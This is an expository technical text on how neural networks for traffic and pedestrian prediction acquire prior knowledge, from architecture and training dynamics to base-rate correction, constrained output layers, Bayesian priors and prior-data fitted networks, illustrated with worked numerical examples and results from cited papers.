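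The architecture can determine much of the result. *An analytic theory of convolutional neural network inverse problems solvers* (2026) presents a formula that restores noisy images using only small local patches from the training images. Its results closely matched the output of trained convolutional networks, and when the noise was strong, this held even for images unlike the training data. Smaller design choices also matter. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020), adding a layer that keeps only the strongest response in each small region of an image reduced the average error in sorting pictures of clothing into two groups from 2.25% to 1.96%.

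The architecture only limits which functions a network can represent. According to *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (2026), the optimiser, which adjusts the weights, selects one function from that set. The selection also depends on the starting weights. *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias* (2025) reports that architectures performed very differently when training started from random weights, and that starting from weights tuned for the purpose reduced these differences and sometimes removed them. Pretraining also relies on the influence of starting weights, but the usual random ones contain no information about traffic.

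Most networks learn by stochastic gradient descent (SGD) or a variant, which adjusts the weights in small steps, each computed from a small batch of examples. In the 2020 experiments by Mingard and colleagues, the same network misclassified 1.13% of handwritten digits when trained with batches of 32 images and 2.67% with batches of 512. Making the steps four times as large reduced the error with batches of 512 to 2.14%.

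Theorists have shown that when a straight boundary can separate two classes, SGD on a linear classifier tends towards the boundary that lies as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side. Adding pedestrian examples that lie well away from that boundary does not move it, whether there are 50 of them or 5,000. In this simple case, the boundary SGD tends towards therefore does not depend on the base rate.

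### Random weights as a prior over functions

Although nobody can interpret a prior over single weights, it implies a prior over functions. Drawing all the weights at random gives a network that computes some function before any training, and repeated draws give a distribution over functions. For a network with one hidden layer of H units, the output is:

f(x) = b + Σ vⱼ hⱼ(x)

Here hⱼ(x) is the output of hidden unit j, vⱼ is its outgoing weight and b is a constant. Suppose the outgoing weights are independent, with mean zero and variance σᵥ²/H. As H grows, f(x) becomes a sum of many small independent random terms, so its distribution approaches a Gaussian. In 1994, Radford Neal proved that the whole function then tends to a Gaussian process, which means that the outputs for any finite set of inputs have a joint Gaussian distribution. If b also has mean zero and variance σ_b², the mean of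 the process is zero and its covariance is:

cov(f(x), f(x′)) = σ_b² + σᵥ² × E[h(x) h(x′)]

E stands for the average over the random weights and constants that feed a hidden unit. Later work extended the result to deeper networks and other architectures.

The covariance is large when two inputs activate the same hidden units. The implied prior is therefore that situations with similar input values have similar outcomes. This assumption is reasonable for two cyclists who are 20 and 21 metres from an intersection, but less reasonable for two camera images that differ only in the few pixels showing a raised arm. If f(x) is used as z, a mean of zero again corresponds to an average prediction of 50%.

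Updating this prior on the training data gives a posterior over functions. If SGD found functions in proportion to their posterior probability, ordinary training would be a form of Bayesian inference. Early work looked for this correspondence in the weights. According to *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017), SGD with a constant learning rate eventually keeps moving around an optimum, and with suitable settings the weights it visits are approximate samples from the posterior. *A Bayesian Perspective* adds that the match requires gradient noise to be constant and equally strong in every direction, which neural networks do not generally satisfy.

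Mingard and colleagues compared functions instead of weights. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units on 10,000 images to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones, and stopped as soon as it classified every training image correctly. They treated its answers on 100 test images as one of about 10³⁰ possible functions. They repeated this a million times from new random weights, and also drew a million functions from the posterior of the matching Gaussian process.

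The 913 functions found in both samples accounted for 97.7% of the trained networks and 99.96% of the posterior draws. The average test error was 1.88% for the trained networks and 1.61% for the posterior. For common functions, the probabilities under training and under the posterior usually agreed to within a factor of ten. That is very close on a scale of 10³⁰, but a factor of ten could easily change a decision to brake. A single trained network is also at best one draw from the posterior, so estimating the posterior predictive would require many. Mingard and colleagues see their result as support for averaging the predictions of several networks.

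The match was much weaker when 20% of the training images had random labels. The shared functions still made up 99.3% of the posterior draws but only 24.3% of the trained networks, and the trained networks had an error of 13.4%, compared with 5.8% for the posterior draws. Traffic data resemble this noisier case, because two cyclists who look the same to the sensors can do different things. The experiments therefore give little reason to treat an ordinary traffic predictor as approximately Bayesian.

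### A built-in preference for simple functions

Mingard and colleagues (2025) examined which functions the prior over functions favours, measuring a function's complexity K by how far its table of outputs can be compressed. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2ᴷ, so a function picked at random is almost certainly complex. But in a network with ordinary random weights, the probability of each function falls roughly as 2⁻ᴷ. The two effects cancel, so simple functions as a group are about as probable as complex ones.

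They weakened this preference to test whether it explains generalisation. In networks with tanh units, whose output levels off for large inputs, drawing the starting weights from a distribution eight times as wide makes complex functions more probable. They estimate that the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function, but this did not offset the far greater number of complex functions. The network did much worse than the ordinary one when the correct function was simple, and both did badly when it was very complex. Test error on handwritten digits and small photographs also rose as the distribution of starting weights widened.

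This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the preference itself while keeping the architecture the same. Wider starting weights may also affect how training proceeds, but in the small yes-or-no system, the researchers' Bayesian calculation predicted fairly well which functions trained networks would find. They do not claim to explain why one good network outperforms another, and they expect training to add further preferences, especially in large models.

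A preference for simple functions helps only if the true function is simple in the same sense. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that simple solutions to hard problems probably rely on superficial features that work only in the training context. If every recorded pedestrian who stepped into the road did so at the same crossing, recognising that crossing is simpler than reading body language and fits the data equally well. The resulting predictor would pass a test on further recordings from the same places but fail on a new street.

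Researchers still disagree about how much the optimiser adds to what the architecture provides. They can test this by drawing random weights until a network fits the training data and comparing that network with one trained by SGD. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, note that an earlier such experiment, with at most 32 training examples, favoured SGD, while density estimates on larger datasets often found randomly drawn networks that fit the data to be as good or better. They covered the range in between with 30, 300 and 600 training images, using networks with weights restricted to +1 or −1. The advantage of gradient-based training generally shrank as the training set grew.

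The theoretical results are also mixed. Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, prove that randomly drawn fitting networks generalise worse as they become wider and better as they become deeper. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, prove that such networks do generalise if a small ReLU network could explain the data. With a small network of width w and depth d, a large one of width W and depth D, and n examples, their bound on the error rate grows as:

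w × d × W × D / n

If the small network has width 10 and depth 2 and the large one has width 100 and depth 5, the numerator is 10,000. Even ignoring its constants and logarithms, the bound guarantees nothing until there are more than 10,000 examples. Pool and colleagues had 51 recordings of cyclists. Experiments by Pakman and colleagues suggest that the optimiser matters most with so little data, so settings such as the batch size may have unintended effects on predictions.

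### Far from the training data

Built-in preferences have the most influence on inputs unlike any in the training data, where no recorded outcome can correct them. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) studies fully connected ReLU networks, in which every unit feeds every unit of the next layer. Just outside the range of the training data, the output becomes almost exactly a straight line along any direction from the origin, with a linear fit explaining more than 99% of its variation. The paper proves this for very wide two-layer networks and confirms it in experiments with other sizes.

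Linear extrapolation is dangerous where the true relation curves. Braking distance, for example, grows with the square of speed. For a car that decelerates at 7 m/s², a network that has learned this relation perfectly up to 50 km/h and continues in a straight line from there predicts 41 metres at 100 km/h. The correct distance is 55 metres. Supplying the squared speed as an input would make the relation linear.

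Linear extrapolation is safe when the true relation is linear and the training data cover every direction in which inputs can vary. A cyclist's future position at constant velocity is linear in the present position and velocity. But recordings from a car that follows cyclists contain no oncoming riders, so they may not cover every input direction. Xu and colleagues found much larger errors when the training data covered only some directions, even though the true function was linear.

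If the log-odds z keep changing linearly with an input, the predicted probability approaches 0 or 1. Suppose a network gives a cyclist at 25 km/h a 2% chance of turning, and z falls by 0.3 for every additional km/h. If this trend continues, the network gives a cyclist on a fast electric bicycle at 45 km/h a 0.005% chance of turning. A car that brakes only when this probability is above 0.1% would then overtake, although no cyclist in the training data rode that fast.

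In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023), Kang, Setlur and colleagues found a different pattern in networks with many inputs, such as the pixels of an image. They trained image and text networks on eight datasets with three kinds of loss, then tested them on increasingly unfamiliar inputs. The predictions tended to approach the best single answer a network could give without using the input. With cross-entropy loss, this answer is the share of each class in the training data. A pedestrian predictor that behaved this way would drift towards the base rate in its training recordings.

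They trace the drift to the later layers, where unfamiliar inputs tend to produce weaker signals because these inputs fit the learned weights poorly. The output then depends mainly on the network's constant terms, which together came close to that best single answer. Their proof for a simplified network is less reassuring, because the final constant in that network depends only on the training examples closest to the decision boundary. This constant matches the base rate only if those examples contain the classes in the same proportion as the full dataset.

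*Exactness at Inference* (2026) argues that both patterns occur, but under different conditions. A large number of inputs favours the drift to a constant, as do layers that keep signals within a fixed range. The paper also mentions that predicted class probabilities cannot grow without limit, but this offers little protection because they can still approach 0 or 1.

Whether the constant is safe depends on the decision that follows. Suppose a car brakes when the predicted probability that a pedestrian will step out exceeds 0.1%. If 2% of the pedestrians in the training data stepped out, the car will brake for a pedestrian unlike any in that data. If only 0.05% did, or none at all, it will not brake. Developers who add extra copies of the rare cases raise the constant, which makes the car more cautious about unfamiliar pedestrians, but they also raise the predicted probabilities for familiar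 ones.

Kang and colleagues show that developers can set a network's default by choosing what it predicts. In one test, a network could name the object in an image or abstain. It earned 1 point for a correct answer, lost 4 for a wrong one and got 0 for abstaining. A network trained to predict the points for each option abstained more often as the images became noisier, because its constant for naming any of the ten classes was −3.5 points, below the 0 for abstaining. An ordinary classifier, trained only to name the object, almost never abstained. The equivalent for a car would be to predict a score for overtaking and for braking. The default would be safe only if braking had the higher average score in the training data.

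A developer cannot always rely on the drift towards a constant output. Kang and colleagues found exceptions, including images deliberately altered to mislead the network, and they cannot yet predict when the drift will occur. *Network Inversion for Generating Confidently Classified Counterfeits* (2025) constructed images far from the training data that a network classified with high confidence. Even when the drift does occur, *Exactness at Inference* warns that a plausible constant can be more dangerous than a clearly implausible output. An engineer would question a predicted braking distance of 3 kilometres, but a 2% chance that a pedestrian will step out looks the same whether the network has recognised an ordinary pedestrian or the image is unlike anything in its training data.

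## Putting stated knowledge into a neural network

Engineers can add knowledge to a neural network in the loss, in the last layer, through a physical model, as a prior over the weights, or after training. Some of these methods enforce the knowledge no matter how much training data contradicts it. Others let the data override it, which is safer when the knowledge is wrong but riskier when there is little data.

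### Correcting the base rate

Developers often train on balanced data because a network learns little about an event that hardly ever occurs in its recordings. Suppose half the pedestrians in the training data crossed in front of the car. The network outputs 0.8 for a pedestrian at a kerb where only 1% cross. Bayes' rule gives the correction most easily in terms of odds, the probability of an event divided by the probability that it does not happen. For an observation x:

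odds of crossing given x = [p(x | crosses) / p(x | stays)] × odds of crossing before x

The ratio in brackets measures how strongly the observation points to a crossing. It stays the same at the new kerb if people who cross look the same to the sensors in both places, and so do people who stay. Only the last factor then changes. Let p be the network's output, a the share of crossings in the training data and b the share at the new kerb. Replacing the old odds with the new ones and converting back to a probability gives:

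corrected p = (p × b/a) / (p × b/a + (1 − p) × (1 − b)/(1 − a))

In the example, the first term is 0.8 × 0.01/0.5 = 0.016 and the second is 0.2 × 0.99/0.5 = 0.396. The corrected probability is 0.016 / (0.016 + 0.396), or about 0.039. The correction replaces the unstated 50% prior from the training frequencies with a stated prior of 1%. This lowers the log-odds z by 4.6 for every pedestrian, so a developer can apply the correction by changing one constant in the last layer.

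The same formula turns the 87% for a raised arm at the first cyclist junction into the 38% at the second. The rate can also come from a small probabilistic model. The Beta(2, 98) prior and 50 pedestrians with no event gave a rate of 1.3%, which would lower the network's 0.8 to 0.051.

This knowledge is binding because the formula applies whatever rate the engineer enters. If the true rate is 5%, the correct answer is 17%, but the car uses 3.9%. The correction also fails if people behave differently at the new kerb, for example if more of them step out while looking at a phone. The evidence ratio is then wrong, and changing the constant cannot fix it.

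The correction turns an output of 0.90 into 8.3% and an output of 0.99 into 50%. This makes overconfidence harder to notice, because a network that outputs 0.99 where it should output 0.90 looks only slightly miscalibrated on balanced test data, but its corrected probability at the real kerb is six times too high.

### Penalties for broken rules

A base rate is a single number, whereas a traffic rule or a physical law concerns how predictions relate to inputs or to each other. The usual way to include such knowledge is to add a penalty to the loss:

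total loss = data loss + λ × violation

The violation term measures how far the predictions break the rule, and λ sets the term's weight in the loss. Brosowsky (2023), in *Constrained Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Environments*, describes a network by Karpatne and colleagues that predicts lake temperature at different depths. Water gets denser with depth, and its density depends on its temperature, so the loss penalises temperatures that would put denser water on top of lighter water. Computing this penalty requires no measured temperatures, so developers can apply a penalty of this kind to situations with no recorded outcome.

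λ is hard to choose because it determines whether the data override the stated rule, yet it does not correspond to any quantity in traffic. For example, a network is trained on the 50 pedestrians who all stayed at the kerb, and it gives everyone the same probability p. An engineer is sure that p should be at least 0.5%, and adds a penalty of λ × (0.005 − p)² whenever it is lower. With λ = 50, the penalty is too weak to stop p drifting towards zero. With λ = 1,000, p settles at 0.45%. As with weight decay, the result would be the same for 5,000 pedestrians as for 50.

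Brosowsky points out that a penalty always trades the rule off against the network's main objective and cannot guarantee that the rule holds. Some researchers have instead changed the optimiser so that training has to satisfy the rule. Márquez-Neila and colleagues did this for a network that estimates human poses, requiring the left and right arms to be equally long. Their network performed about as well as one trained with penalties, but the rule applied only to the training images, so the network could still predict unequal arms for a new image.

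### Outputs that cannot break a rule

Brosowsky's own design, ConstraintNet, builds the rule into the last layer. The rule has to define a region that the output must lie in, such as an interval, a triangle or a box. If the region has corners v₁ to v_M, the output is:

ŷ = σ₁(z) × v₁ + … + σ_M(z) × v_M

The earlier layers produce one number for each corner of a convex region, and a softmax function σ turns these numbers into weights. The prediction is the weighted average of the corners, so it always lies inside the region, whatever the network has learned. Suppose a cyclist will be between 4 and 6 metres further on after one second, so the corners are 4 and 6 metres. If the earlier layers produce 0 and 1.1, the weights are 25% and 75%, and the prediction is 5.5 metres.

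The region can change with every input. A map or a rule-based program supplies the corners, and the earlier layers also receive them as input, because the same weights give different positions when the corners change. During training, Brosowsky draws a random region around the correct answer each time, so that the network learns to give the same answer under different constraints. He first tested the design on photographs of faces, where it kept the predicted eyes above the predicted nose. The weakness of the approach is that a rule can be wrong, as this one would be for someone hanging upside down.

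The engineer's minimum of 0.5% is easy to enforce this way. The two corners are 0.5% and 100%, so the 50 uneventful pedestrians push p towards 0.5% but never below it. If the true rate is 0.1%, even five million pedestrians would not correct the network.

Brosowsky also trained a network in a simulator to follow the car ahead. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, the formal distance rules mentioned earlier, set an upper limit on acceleration in each situation. He compared ConstraintNet with two simpler methods, one that cut off accelerations above this limit after the network and one that did so in its last layer. ConstraintNet trained fastest and most steadily, but all three methods reduced the crash rate to zero, so the safety came from the limit. The limit depends on assumptions such as how hard the car ahead can brake.

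In a further experiment, networks predicted whether a car in the next lane would cut in or pass, along with its path over the next three seconds. Networks trained on such data often predict two paths that are too similar, so Brosowsky required a sideways distance between them. ConstraintNet gave the best overall results for recognising cut-ins, predicting paths and keeping the two manoeuvres apart. The data contained 1,856 cut-ins and as many passes, so cut-ins had a base rate of 50%. On a motorway where cut-ins are rarer, the predicted probabilities would need the correction described above.

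These methods show that networks can take in stated knowledge. An engineer can put an exact base rate or an unbreakable limit into an ordinary network with a few lines of code. Rules with exceptions are harder to add when the engineer wants the data to influence the predictions too.

### Combining a network with another model

In a hybrid, a network handles the part that people cannot write down, and a physical or probabilistic model handles the rest. Brosowsky describes a trajectory predictor by Cui and colleagues whose network outputs future steering and acceleration instead of positions. A final layer limits these values to what a vehicle can do and calculates the resulting path with a model of vehicle motion. These limits always apply, so the predictor cannot predict that a car will jump sideways. It can still predict that a car will drive into a wall, because that is physically possible.

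A network can also learn only the error of a physical model. Suppose a formula assumes that a car decelerates at 7 m/s², but the real value is 6.5, and the recordings only cover speeds up to 50 km/h. The true braking distance at 100 km/h is 59 metres. A network that learns the whole distance and extrapolates in a straight line, as in the earlier braking example, predicts 45 metres. If it learns only the difference from the formula and extrapolates that in a straight line, the prediction is 58 metres. This prediction is closer because the formula already includes the curved relationship between speed and distance, so the network extrapolates only a small correction.

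This arrangement does not enforce the physics, because the network can add a correction of any size. On inputs far from the training data, a large correction could override a sound formula. A developer can prevent this by limiting the size of the correction, for example with an output layer like ConstraintNet's, but then the hybrid cannot compensate for a physical model that is badly wrong.

Neural networks can also supply evidence to probabilistic models. For example, a developer could use one as the arm detector in the cyclist model described earlier. The network outputs the probability of a raised arm given the image, but the update step needs the probability of the image given a raised arm. To convert the first into the second, the developer has to divide out the base rate of raised arms in the detector's training data.

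Suppose 10% of the training images showed a raised arm, the detector outputs 0.8, and the cyclist model also gave a 10% chance of a raised arm before the image is considered. The detector's output corresponds to odds of 4 to 1, which is 36 times the training odds of 1 to 9, so the evidence ratio is 36. Multiplying the cyclist model's odds of 1 to 9 by this ratio gives an updated probability of 80%. If the developer instead uses 0.8 and 0.2 directly as likelihoods, the result is 31%, because the rarity of raised arms is counted twice, and the car reacts too late to a cyclist who has signalled.

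### Distributions over weights

Bayesian neural networks are the closest equivalent to the probabilistic models of the earlier sections. Each weight has a probability distribution, and the network averages its predictions over many draws from them, which approximates the posterior predictive. Nobody can compute the exact posterior for a large network, so developers usually fit a simpler distribution q(w), for example an independent Gaussian for each weight. They choose q to minimise:

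KL(q(w) ‖ p(w)) − E_q[log p(D | w)]

The first term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much q differs from the prior p(w). The second favors weights that make the training data probable.

The formula can include prior knowledge, but only as a prior over weights, which raises the same difficulty as weight decay. In *Posterior Regularized Bayesian Neural Network Incorporating Soft and Hard Knowledge Constraints*, Huang, Pang and colleagues (2022) consider it often impossible to choose a meaningful prior for deep networks. With the usual zero-mean Gaussian prior, a Bayesian neural network can represent uncertainty about pedestrians, but it starts with no more knowledge of them than an ordinary network.

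A prior over functions avoids the problem by judging weights by the predictions they lead to. Huang and colleagues describe an earlier method, the output-constrained Bayesian neural network, which changes the prior to:

new p(w) = p(w) × exp(f) / Z

The score f is zero if the network with weights w obeys the rule and negative if it breaks it, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Under the Gaussian prior alone, a network that gives an ordinary pedestrian a 2% chance of stepping out is as probable as its mirror image, which gives 98%. If every network that gives more than 50% gets a score of −5, the mirror image becomes about 150 times less probable. Data can still outweigh the rule. Each pedestrian who steps out is 49 times as probable under the mirror image, so two in a row would reverse the preference.

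Huang and colleagues object that Z is often hard to calculate and that the method mainly handles rules about whether an output lies in a given region. It also gives no guidance on how to weigh several rules against each other. Their alternative, posterior regularization, leaves the prior alone and adds the rule to the training objective:

KL(q(w) ‖ p(w)) − E_q[log p(D | w)] − λ × E_q[f]

This is a soft constraint, similar to a penalty in an ordinary network, but it acts on the average over q, so it also affects how uncertain the network is. A hard constraint requires the average score to reach a set level, and the algorithm raises each rule's weight until it does.

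The researchers tested the hard version on an artificial curve. The training data covered inputs from 0.1 to 0.65, and the test data covered 0.08 to 1. The rules were a lower bound, an upper bound and the requirement that the curve never fall. A Bayesian network without the rules broke the upper bound at 77 of 200 test points and had a mean squared error of 0.23. With the hard constraints, it broke no rules and its error was 0.005. The output-constrained prior reduced the error to between 0.008 and 0.086, depending on weights that the researchers set by hand, but it always broke at least one rule. The test suits the method well because the rules closely describe the true curve in the region that has no training data. Even a hard constraint of this kind is weaker than ConstraintNet, because training enforces it only on the inputs that the algorithm checks.

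The soft version had less effect in a realistic case. Huang and colleagues used radar tracks of 7,542 landings on one runway in Atlanta to predict the last 15 seconds before touchdown from the preceding 35 seconds. The rules required altitude to fall, apart from small fluctuations, and position, speed and altitude to stay within plausible ranges. The number of altitude violations fell by only a third, from 675 to 454. The mean squared error fell by 6% over the whole 15 seconds and by almost half for the altitude at the final point. The network also became more certain, which would be dangerous if it were wrong just as often. But a score that penalises both errors and misplaced confidence improved by 40%, so most of the added certainty seems justified.

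### A traffic rule as the first training task

Vehicles nearly always stay on drivable ground, but because there are exceptions, this rule should not be binding. Schlauch, Klein and Wirth (2022), in *Informed Priors for Knowledge Integration in Trajectory Prediction*, turn the rule into a prior over weights without anyone having to interpret a weight. They first train a Bayesian neural network to recognise which paths obey the rule, then use the resulting distribution over weights as the prior for learning from real traffic.

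They started from CoverNet, a network that receives a picture of the scene from above and chooses among a fixed set of possible paths, 415 in the main experiments. For the first task, a program uses the map to label each of the 415 paths in every scene according to whether it lies entirely on drivable ground. Nobody has to observe what a driver did. Training on these labels gives a distribution q₁ over the weights. For the second task, the correct answer is the candidate closest to the path that the vehicle actually took, and training maximises:

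E_q[log p(D | w)] − β × KL(q(w) ‖ q₁(w))

This is the earlier objective with the sign reversed and q₁ in place of the uninformative prior. A smaller β makes the prior weaker. The rule therefore matters most where observations are scarce, and enough observations of real vehicles leaving the road would outweigh it.

The data came from nuScenes, a public collection of 1,000 traffic scenes, each 20 seconds long. The full training set had 32,186 observations, and Schlauch and colleagues repeated the experiments with half and with a tenth of them. They always used all the scenes for the rule task, on the grounds that maps are much cheaper than observations. The table gives averages over three runs. The error is the average distance between the most probable path and the real one.

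| Network | Error, all data | Error, 10% of data | Log-likelihood, all data | Log-likelihood, 10% of data | Predictions on drivable ground, 10% of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CoverNet | 4.77 m | 6.37 m | −3.40 | −4.46 | 85% |
| With a penalty for leaving drivable ground | 4.88 m | 6.77 m | −3.58 | −4.48 | 84% |
| Pretrained on the rule, then trained as usual | 4.70 m | 6.41 m | −3.24 | −4.36 | 98% |
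| Bayesian, uninformative prior | 4.13 m | 6.03 m | −3.14 | −4.53 | 82% |
| Bayesian, rule as prior | 3.99 m | 5.51 m | −2.98 | −3.86 | 91% |

The network with the rule as its prior had the smallest errors and the best log-likelihood, but much of its lead over the ordinary network did not come from the rule. With all the data, its error was 0.78 metres smaller than the ordinary network's, and the Bayesian network without the rule already had an error 0.64 metres smaller. Both Bayesian networks have twice as many parameters as the ordinary network and trained for 2,000 passes through the data instead of 20. The fair comparison is therefore between the last two rows. On average, the rule raised the probability assigned to the correct path by a factor of about 1.2 with all the data and almost two with a tenth of it.

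As Schlauch and colleagues emphasise, their method can match the ordinary network with half the data. However, the Bayesian network without the rule also beat the ordinary network with half the data, with an error of 4.61 metres. The rule's benefit is clearest with 10% of the data, where it accounts for 0.52 metres of the 0.86-metre reduction in error.

The penalty did badly. It kept more predictions on drivable ground when the network had all the data, but not when it had a tenth of it, and the errors were larger in both cases. The researchers tried values of λ between 0.01 and 1 and found 0.01, the weakest penalty in that range, to be best. They tuned λ on the full data, so a different value might have worked better with less data.

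Pretraining on the rule kept the most predictions on drivable ground but did not make them accurate. Schlauch and colleagues suspect that it biases the network too much towards the rule. Even when a vehicle stays on the road, the closest of the 415 candidates, which counts as the correct answer, may cross the edge, so a network that always followed the rule would get such cases wrong.

### A cheaper version, and less data

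Training the Bayesian network on a tenth of the nuScenes data took about 120 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 6 for the ordinary network. *Informed Spectral Normalized Gaussian Processes for Trajectory Prediction* (Schlauch, Wirth and Klein, 2024) reduced this to 8 hours by treating only the last layer, which approximates a Gaussian process, as uncertain. Each weight in the earlier layers has a single value, and those layers are limited in how strongly they can stretch or compress differences between inputs, so that unfamiliar scenes remain distinguishable from familiar ones when they reach the last layer.

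The rule again comes first. When training on real traffic begins, the loss for the last layer gains the term:

(λ/2) × (w − w₁)ᵀ P (w − w₁)

Here w₁ contains the weights learned from the rule, and the matrix P represents how precisely the rule determined them. Unlike weight decay, this term pulls the weights towards values that satisfy the rule, and it pulls hardest on the weights that the rule determined most precisely. For the earlier layers, a simpler version pulls all the weights equally.

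The next table shows the error and the log-likelihood on nuScenes, averaged over five runs. One per cent of the data is about 320 observations. A predictor that gave all 415 paths the same probability would have a log-likelihood of −6.03.

| Training data | Ordinary CoverNet | New network, no rule | New network, rule as prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4.92 m, −3.47 | 4.53 m, −3.23 | 4.45 m, −3.19 |
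| 10% | 5.89 m, −3.99 | 5.00 m, −3.60 | 4.96 m, −3.52 |
| 1% | 8.39 m, −5.23 | 6.33 m, −5.48 | 5.39 m, −4.40 |

The rule made almost no difference when data was plentiful, but with 320 observations it reduced the error by nearly a metre and made the correct path about three times as probable. The network could still break the rule. With those 320 observations, only 79% of its predictions stayed on drivable ground, compared with 70% without the rule and 81% for the ordinary network.

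The second dataset, Argoverse 2, is larger, with 161,379 training observations from six American cities. Even when training used only 1% of them, the rule reduced the error only from 5.02 to 5.00 metres, while the log-likelihood rose from −3.96 to −3.75. Schlauch and colleagues explain that knowing where a vehicle can drive rules out many paths but does not help to choose among the rest. Ordinary pretraining on the rule had a slightly better log-likelihood than the new method with 30% of the data or more, but a worse one with 10% or less.

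They also claim that the rule makes the network more robust in cities it was not trained on, but the evidence for this is weak. A network trained in Boston and tested in Singapore had an error of 4.82 metres with the rule and 4.94 without it. When trained in Singapore and tested in Boston, the network had an error of 5.36 metres with the rule and 5.38 without it. For networks trained in Palo Alto or Miami and tested in the other American cities, the error was 0.02 metres larger with the rule.

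The method accepts any knowledge that a developer can turn into labels for the outputs the network will later predict. Schlauch and colleagues suggest adding rules about lane markings and traffic signals. The strength of such a prior needs to be set as carefully as the expert's Beta distribution. Under Bayes' rule, each artificial label counts as an observation, so a program that labels a million scenes can produce a prior as hard for real data to shift as Beta(2, 998). Developers can weaken the prior with β or λ, but in 2024 Schlauch and colleagues set these strengths with a simple formula based on the size of the dataset, without tuning them or stating how many real observations the rule should count for.

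### The methods compared

| Method | Kind of knowledge | Binding? | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base-rate correction | How often an event occurs | Yes | The rate is wrong, or people behave differently in the new place |
| Penalty in the loss | Rules and physical laws | No | The penalty is too weak, or new inputs break the rule |
| Constrained output layer | A region that the output must lie in | Yes | A real case falls outside the region |
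| Physical model as the last layer | Laws of motion | Yes | The path is physically possible but absurd |
| Network that corrects a physical model | Laws of motion | No | The correction grows too large far from the data |
| Prior over functions | Which outputs are plausible | No | The prior is hard to compute, or several rules conflict |
| Posterior regularization | Bounds, trends and similar rules | Only the hard version, on inputs checked in training | Many violations remain, or new inputs break the rule |
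| Rule as a first training task | Anything that can label the network's outputs | No | The prior has the wrong strength, or the rule leaves too many options open |

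## Networks that learn a prior from other tasks

A network can also learn prior knowledge from other data, without anyone stating it. Suppose developers have long records from many kerbs. The share of pedestrians who step out averages 2%, with a standard deviation of 1.4 percentage points between kerbs. Beta(2, 98) has the same mean and standard deviation, so the records yield the prior that the experts supplied earlier. The records also determine how much weight the prior has relative to new data. If the standard deviation were only 0.44 percentage points, the matching prior would be Beta(20, 980), and observing 50 pedestrians who all stay on the kerb at a new site would lower the estimate only from 2% to 1.9%.

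Statisticians call this approach empirical Bayes. It is easy here because the knowledge is a single rate. A network that processes camera images may have millions of weights, so it needs another way to carry over what it learned from other tasks.

### Pretraining as a prior

Pretraining means training a network on a large general dataset before training it on the task of interest. Usually only the weights carry over, as the starting point for the second round of training. Shwartz-Ziv, Goldblum and colleagues (2022), in *Pre-Train Your Loss*, argue that a starting point contains little information, because a good optimiser should reach much the same solution from anywhere. They therefore turn pretraining into a prior. They continue the pretraining for a short while, record the weights along the way and fit a Gaussian distribution to them, with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. They then add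 this term to the loss for the new task:

(1/2λ) × (w − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (w − μ)

The term has the same form as the one Schlauch and colleagues used for their drivable-ground rule, but this prior comes from another learning task.

The factor λ ≥ 1 widens the prior. Without it, more pretraining data would make the prior narrower, although certainty about the old task does not justify certainty about the new one. Suppose the pretraining data contain 100,000 pedestrians in other towns, of whom 2,000 stepped out. Used directly, these data give the prior Beta(2000, 98000). If the true rate at the new kerb is 5% and 250 of 5,000 pedestrians step out there, the estimate rises only from 2% to 2.1%. Increasing the prior's variance about a thousandfold gives Beta(2, 98), and the same observations then raise the estimate to 4.9%.

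Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues pretrained a network on a large collection of photographs without using labels, then had it sort smaller photographs into 10 or 100 classes. The learned covariance consistently performed better than one with equal variance in every direction, so pretraining had provided a useful covariance as well as a good central value. Accuracy could be good or poor depending on λ, and too small a value did much more harm than too large a one. They chose λ by testing several values on held-out data from the new task.

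Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues argue that a prior can be learned from data, since every informative prior is based on earlier data. They require only that the prior not use the labelled data reserved for the later update.

### Training on simulated tasks

Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021), in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*, trained a network to do the updating itself. Their prior-data fitted network receives a whole dataset and a new case as input, and outputs a probability distribution for the outcome of that case. For the kerb, training would repeat these steps many times:

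1. Draw a task from the prior. A task here is a kerb, so a program draws a rate θ from Beta(2, 98).
2. Draw data from the task. The program simulates 51 pedestrians, each of whom steps out with probability θ.
3. Give the network the outcomes of 50 pedestrians and hide the outcome of the last one.
4. Compute the loss, −log q(y | x, D), where D is the visible data, x describes the last pedestrian, y is the hidden outcome and q is the probability that the network gave it.
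5. Adjust the weights to reduce the loss, then start again with a new kerb.

The weights stay fixed after training. An engineer enters the 50 real pedestrians and gets a prediction at once.

The method works because of how the program generates the hidden outcomes. Each kerb comes from the prior and each dataset comes from its kerb, so the outcomes that follow a given dataset D occur with the frequencies p(y | x, D). That is the posterior predictive. Averaged over those outcomes, the loss is:

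−Σ p(y | x, D) log q(y | x, D) = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q)

The entropy H(p) does not depend on the network. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise, so the loss is lowest when the network outputs the posterior predictive.

Among simulated kerbs where the first 50 pedestrians stay put, the next one steps out in 2 of 150 cases. A network that outputs 1.3% for these kerbs has an average loss of 0.071, compared with 0.093 if it outputs 0.1% and 0.091 if it outputs 5%. An ordinary network trained on the 50 real pedestrians, who all stayed put, can always reduce its loss by moving its output closer to zero. On the simulated kerbs, moving below 1.3% raises the loss, because some of the pedestrians the network has to predict do step out.

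The argument assumes that the network is flexible enough and that training reaches the lowest possible loss. Müller and colleagues tested this on Gaussian processes, where a formula gives the exact answer. The network's means and confidence intervals were almost indistinguishable from the exact ones, and they came closer with more simulated datasets. For Gaussian processes with unknown settings, which have no exact formula, the network came closer to the correct predictions than two standard approximations and was more than 200 times faster. *Universal priors* (2026) reports a similar check on a different estimation problem, in which a pretrained network came very close to the exact Bayesian estimator.

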